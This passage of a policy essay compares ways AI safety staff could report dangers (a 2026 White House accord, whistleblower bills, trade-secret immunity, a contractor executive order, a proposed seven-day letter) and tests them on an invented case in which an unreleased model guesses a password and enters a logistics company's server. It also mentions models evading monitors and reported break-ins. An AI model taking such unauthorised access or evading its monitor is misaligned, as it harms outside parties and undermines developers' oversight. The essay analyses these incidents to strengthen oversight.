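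Six companies have now promised something similar. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Each company agreed to put internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

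Read literally, those words give some safety staff direct access to directors. But the accord does not specify when a team may report, whether executives may edit the report first, or how soon the committee must respond. The internal team could work for the same executive whose controls it checks, which Schuett's scheme would rule out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, so each company can pick its own. The auditor's findings go to the committee, with no requirement to send them to the government or publish them.

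The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it morally binding. The administration met the signatories on 3 December and set some dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Nobody has yet explained what "independent" means for that committee. OpenAI's existing safety committee might qualify even though most of the directors eligible to sit on it also govern the company.

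### Reports to regulators and Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would bar AI companies from retaliating against current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), an AI violation includes breaking federal law in developing or using AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let hackers or foreign entities obtain AI technology. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies.

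The bill would protect more people than California's SB 53, which leaves out contractors. It would also cover some dangers that break no law, and they would not have to meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

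Even under a good statute, employees would have trouble proving retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the uncertainty may discourage colleagues from speaking up.

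The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was awaiting a House committee hearing in September. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped draft the wider package, said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that removed California's protection for safety employees, Grassley's bill would matter much more.

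Neither bill, as these accounts describe it, requires a company to pass on its safety team's own report. A private version of the seven-day letter could do so by combining the inspector general's procedure with the fallback that section 10A gives a company's auditor:

1. The head of the safety team logs a serious finding and writes to the chief executive within one day.
2. By the end of the seventh day after the log entry, the chief executive sends the letter, unaltered but with any comments, to the board's safety committee and a named regulator.
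3. If the team has no proof of delivery by then, it sends the letter itself on the next business day.

The seven days would run from the log entry because the two sides could otherwise spend weeks arguing over a draft. A law could also set fixed triggers, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, to reduce the judgement needed to decide what is "serious". Such a trigger might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. The head of the team would also need some job security. At a minimum, the company should have to give the board committee and the regulator advance notice of any dismissal, with reasons.

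### Reports to the public

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

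- They would not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away money an employee had already earned.
- They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns with any of these bodies or the public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

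The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. They were therefore asking for publication mainly as a last resort.

Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's equity after press coverage, Sayidali and colleagues write, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage safety concerns. California now requires large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel, but the reports go to the company's own officers and directors, not to an outside expert body. There has been the least progress on the last principle, since neither California's AI law nor Anthropic's promise covers disclosing confidential information to the public.

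A scheduled safety report would depend less on one person's courage. The head of the safety team would sign it and publish it on fixed dates, and management could attach a reply but not change the text. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this, but the company's executives approve them. Under the stricter version, the company could redact passages only for reasons listed in advance. It would mark each redaction and send the full text to a regulator within seven days, as inspectors general do for Congress with their lists of contract audits.

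The most useful requirement for such a report would be to disclose any interference with the team's work, including cancelled tests, refused data and cuts to its staff or computing budget. Few executives would want to explain publicly why they stopped a test. But the team's members would still be employees and might leave out interference to keep their jobs or preserve good relations, so a report of no interference might prove little, as at the housing agency. Reports on a fixed schedule could also miss the most important decision, so the team should have to publish an extra report before the release of any significantly more capable model.

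### What the law lets employees disclose now

Federal law already protects some confidential reports to the government. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives people, including contractors and consultants, immunity from federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's agreement, the employer cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade secret case.

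The words "violation of law" exclude much of what worries a safety team. An engineer has the immunity when telling an official that managers lied in a report required by SB 53, but may not have it when saying that a lawful release is reckless. The section also does not cover disclosures to journalists or to a company that a model has attacked, and it does not excuse breaking into files to get the evidence.

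AI safety staff who disclose concerns face legal risks beyond trade secret law. A confidentiality agreement can cover information that is not a trade secret, such as a colleague's doubts about a test, and a non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers privately held AI developers. It would help an employee whose company told investors that its test systems had no internet access when the safety team knew otherwise, but it would not help if the company had described a dangerous model honestly.

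Employees of federal contractors have a broader right to report dangers. Two statutes protect them when they report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to recipients including members of Congress and representatives of congressional committees, according to The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). One statute covers most civilian agencies, and the other covers the Defense Department and NASA. Both also protect reports to inspectors general. A safety researcher at a developer with a federal contract may therefore be able to report a danger to an inspector general even if it breaks no law, though a court might require some connection with the contract.

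### The November 2026 order on contractors

Congress is likely to question AI developers much more closely in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among many other subjects. On 20 November Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Federal contractors must now tell the White House and the contracting agency immediately about any congressional request "respecting the contractors' communications or work with the executive branch". They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege.

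Among AI developers, the order covers only federal contractors and subcontractors. It does not define "federal contractor", and Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) warns that the term could cover any company with a federal contract, however small a part of its business that is. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The order probably applies to any of them that still does federal work.

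Whether the order applies also depends on the subject of the request. If a committee asked a developer what it had told the White House about the accord, the order would apply, because the question concerns communications with the executive branch. The order probably wouldn't cover a request for the records of a test the company ran for its own purposes. But it covers more than subpoenas and letters from committee chairs, according to The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* (2026), and agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey, so a cautious legal department might report every question from Congress.

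The order has no provisions about employees, and it cannot repeal the statutes that protect them. A researcher who writes to a committee without being asked is not answering a request to the company. Managers may wrongly think the order lets them stop such contacts, especially once committees advertise for tips.

It is still uncertain how the order will work in practice. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that the order took effect at once but binds contractors only once agencies impose its duties on them, and that the White House budget office has no deadline for its guidance. The administration argues that uncoordinated replies to Congress force it into duplicate lawsuits and make agencies reluctant to share sensitive information. Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, replies in Talking Points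 Memo's *The Mother of All Cover-Ups* that White House clearance of everything that reaches Congress "isn't the law". A developer could be held in contempt of Congress for obeying the White House, or lose its contracts for obeying Congress.

### Objections to wider disclosure

One careless disclosure can permanently expose a company's trade secret. For example, a competitor might learn a training method from the appendix to a safety report. But a warning that a model entered a third party's server seldom needs to describe how the company trained it. Disclosure is harder when a fault can't be explained without the secret, such as an unexpected effect of the training method itself. In that case, the full account could go to a regulator, and the public version could state that the omitted passage affects the conclusion.

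Some details, such as instructions for disabling a monitor, would be dangerous to publish even if they had no commercial value. The intelligence agencies show their most sensitive complaints to a few cleared readers, and a regulator could do the same. The public could still learn that a problem exists. If even that would point attackers to an open weakness, publication should wait for the repair, but only until a set deadline, so that the company cannot keep the problem secret by never finishing the repair.

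Safety staff will also raise false alarms or misread the evidence, as Anthropic did in its first account of its models' break-ins. A mistaken report takes up an hour or two of a board committee's time, but the same mistake in a newspaper could lose the company customers and make the next warning less credible. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for a larger audience, and to let management reply to every report. Staff seem unlikely to file too many reports if the threshold is high, since auditors send the SEC very few.

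The objection that people will stop writing things down is harder to answer. An engineer who expects a regulator to read the team's messages may raise doubts by telephone or not at all, leaving investigators with fewer records after an accident. A law could reduce this effect by requiring the company to hand over only signed findings and automatic logs, not drafts or chat messages. It could also bar private lawsuits based on the letter, as section 10A does for an auditor's report to the SEC. People would probably still be less frank. But secrecy can also keep staff from speaking up, and the signatories of the 2024 letter complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

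A researcher who can show that a model evaded its monitor may know little about computer-crime law or national security. This is a good reason not to let the safety team decide everything that follows, but a weaker reason to stop it from reporting what it saw. Like inspectors general, safety staff could recommend changes and leave the decision to management. They could keep to facts from their own work and state how sure they are. The recipient would need people who can judge the report, and the shortage of experts that Schuett describes in internal audit could easily affect regulators too.

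### An invented break-in on 1 March 2027

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model. On Monday 1 March 2027, its safety team finds that the model guessed a password, entered a logistics company's server and read internal files. Nobody was hurt, the files contained no personal data and the model did not deceive its developer. The password still works. The chief executive wants to tell nobody until the company finishes its investigation in mid-April.

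The incident probably falls outside the definitions in California, New York and Illinois, so no state deadline applies. The table assumes that each proposal is in force and that the scheduled report covers the six months to 31 March.

| Proposed right | Day 1 (2 March) | Day 7 (8 March) | Day 15 (16 March) | Day 30 (31 March) | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit and a board committee | Tell the head of internal audit, who can alert the committee | Show the committee the logs | Report that management has not acted | Ask the committee again to overrule management | Everything, as far as outsiders are concerned |
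| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Report a suspected breach of federal law to the government | The same | Also report the delay, if it endangers the public | The same | The report itself, unless officials release it |
| Private seven-day letter | Send the letter to the chief executive | Get proof that the committee and regulator have it, or send it the next day | Answer the regulator's questions | Send the regulator an update | The victim's name and the method of entry, from the public |
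| "Right to Warn" principles | Report anonymously to the board, a regulator or an expert body | Press for an answer | Try another of these recipients | Go public if these routes have failed | Trade secrets and any details the warning does not need |
| Scheduled safety report | Log the incident | Add new findings | Record any interference | Close the period, with publication due on 30 April | Passages redacted on the listed grounds |

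The board route is the quickest and exposes the fewest secrets. If the committee can give orders, it could settle the matter on 2 March by telling the chief executive to call the logistics company. If it sides with him, this route is exhausted.

Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reported the incident to the government, but the employee could not be sure that the incident qualified. Computer-crime laws generally punish intentional access, and nobody at the developer intended the access. By 16 March the employee could argue that the developer had failed to respond to a specific danger, although one weak password at a logistics company may not threaten public safety. The reasonable-belief standard would help the employee, and the trade secret immunity would also help if the employee suspected a crime and gave the logs to an official in confidence.

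With the private letter, the employee would not have to make that argument, because the break-in would be a fixed trigger. The chief executive could attach his reasons for waiting, which might be good, but the regulator would still know by 8 March and could warn the logistics company that day. The "Right to Warn" principles have no timetable, so the team and the company could disagree on 31 March about whether the other routes had failed or were just slow.

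None of the five proposals clearly lets the team telephone the logistics company on 2 March, although only that company can change the password. A narrow right to warn the owner of an affected system would be worth adding to any of them. The warning need only give the time of the break-in, the server and the weakness. The team could leave out the model's name, its abilities and the purpose of the test, so the developer would give up very little.
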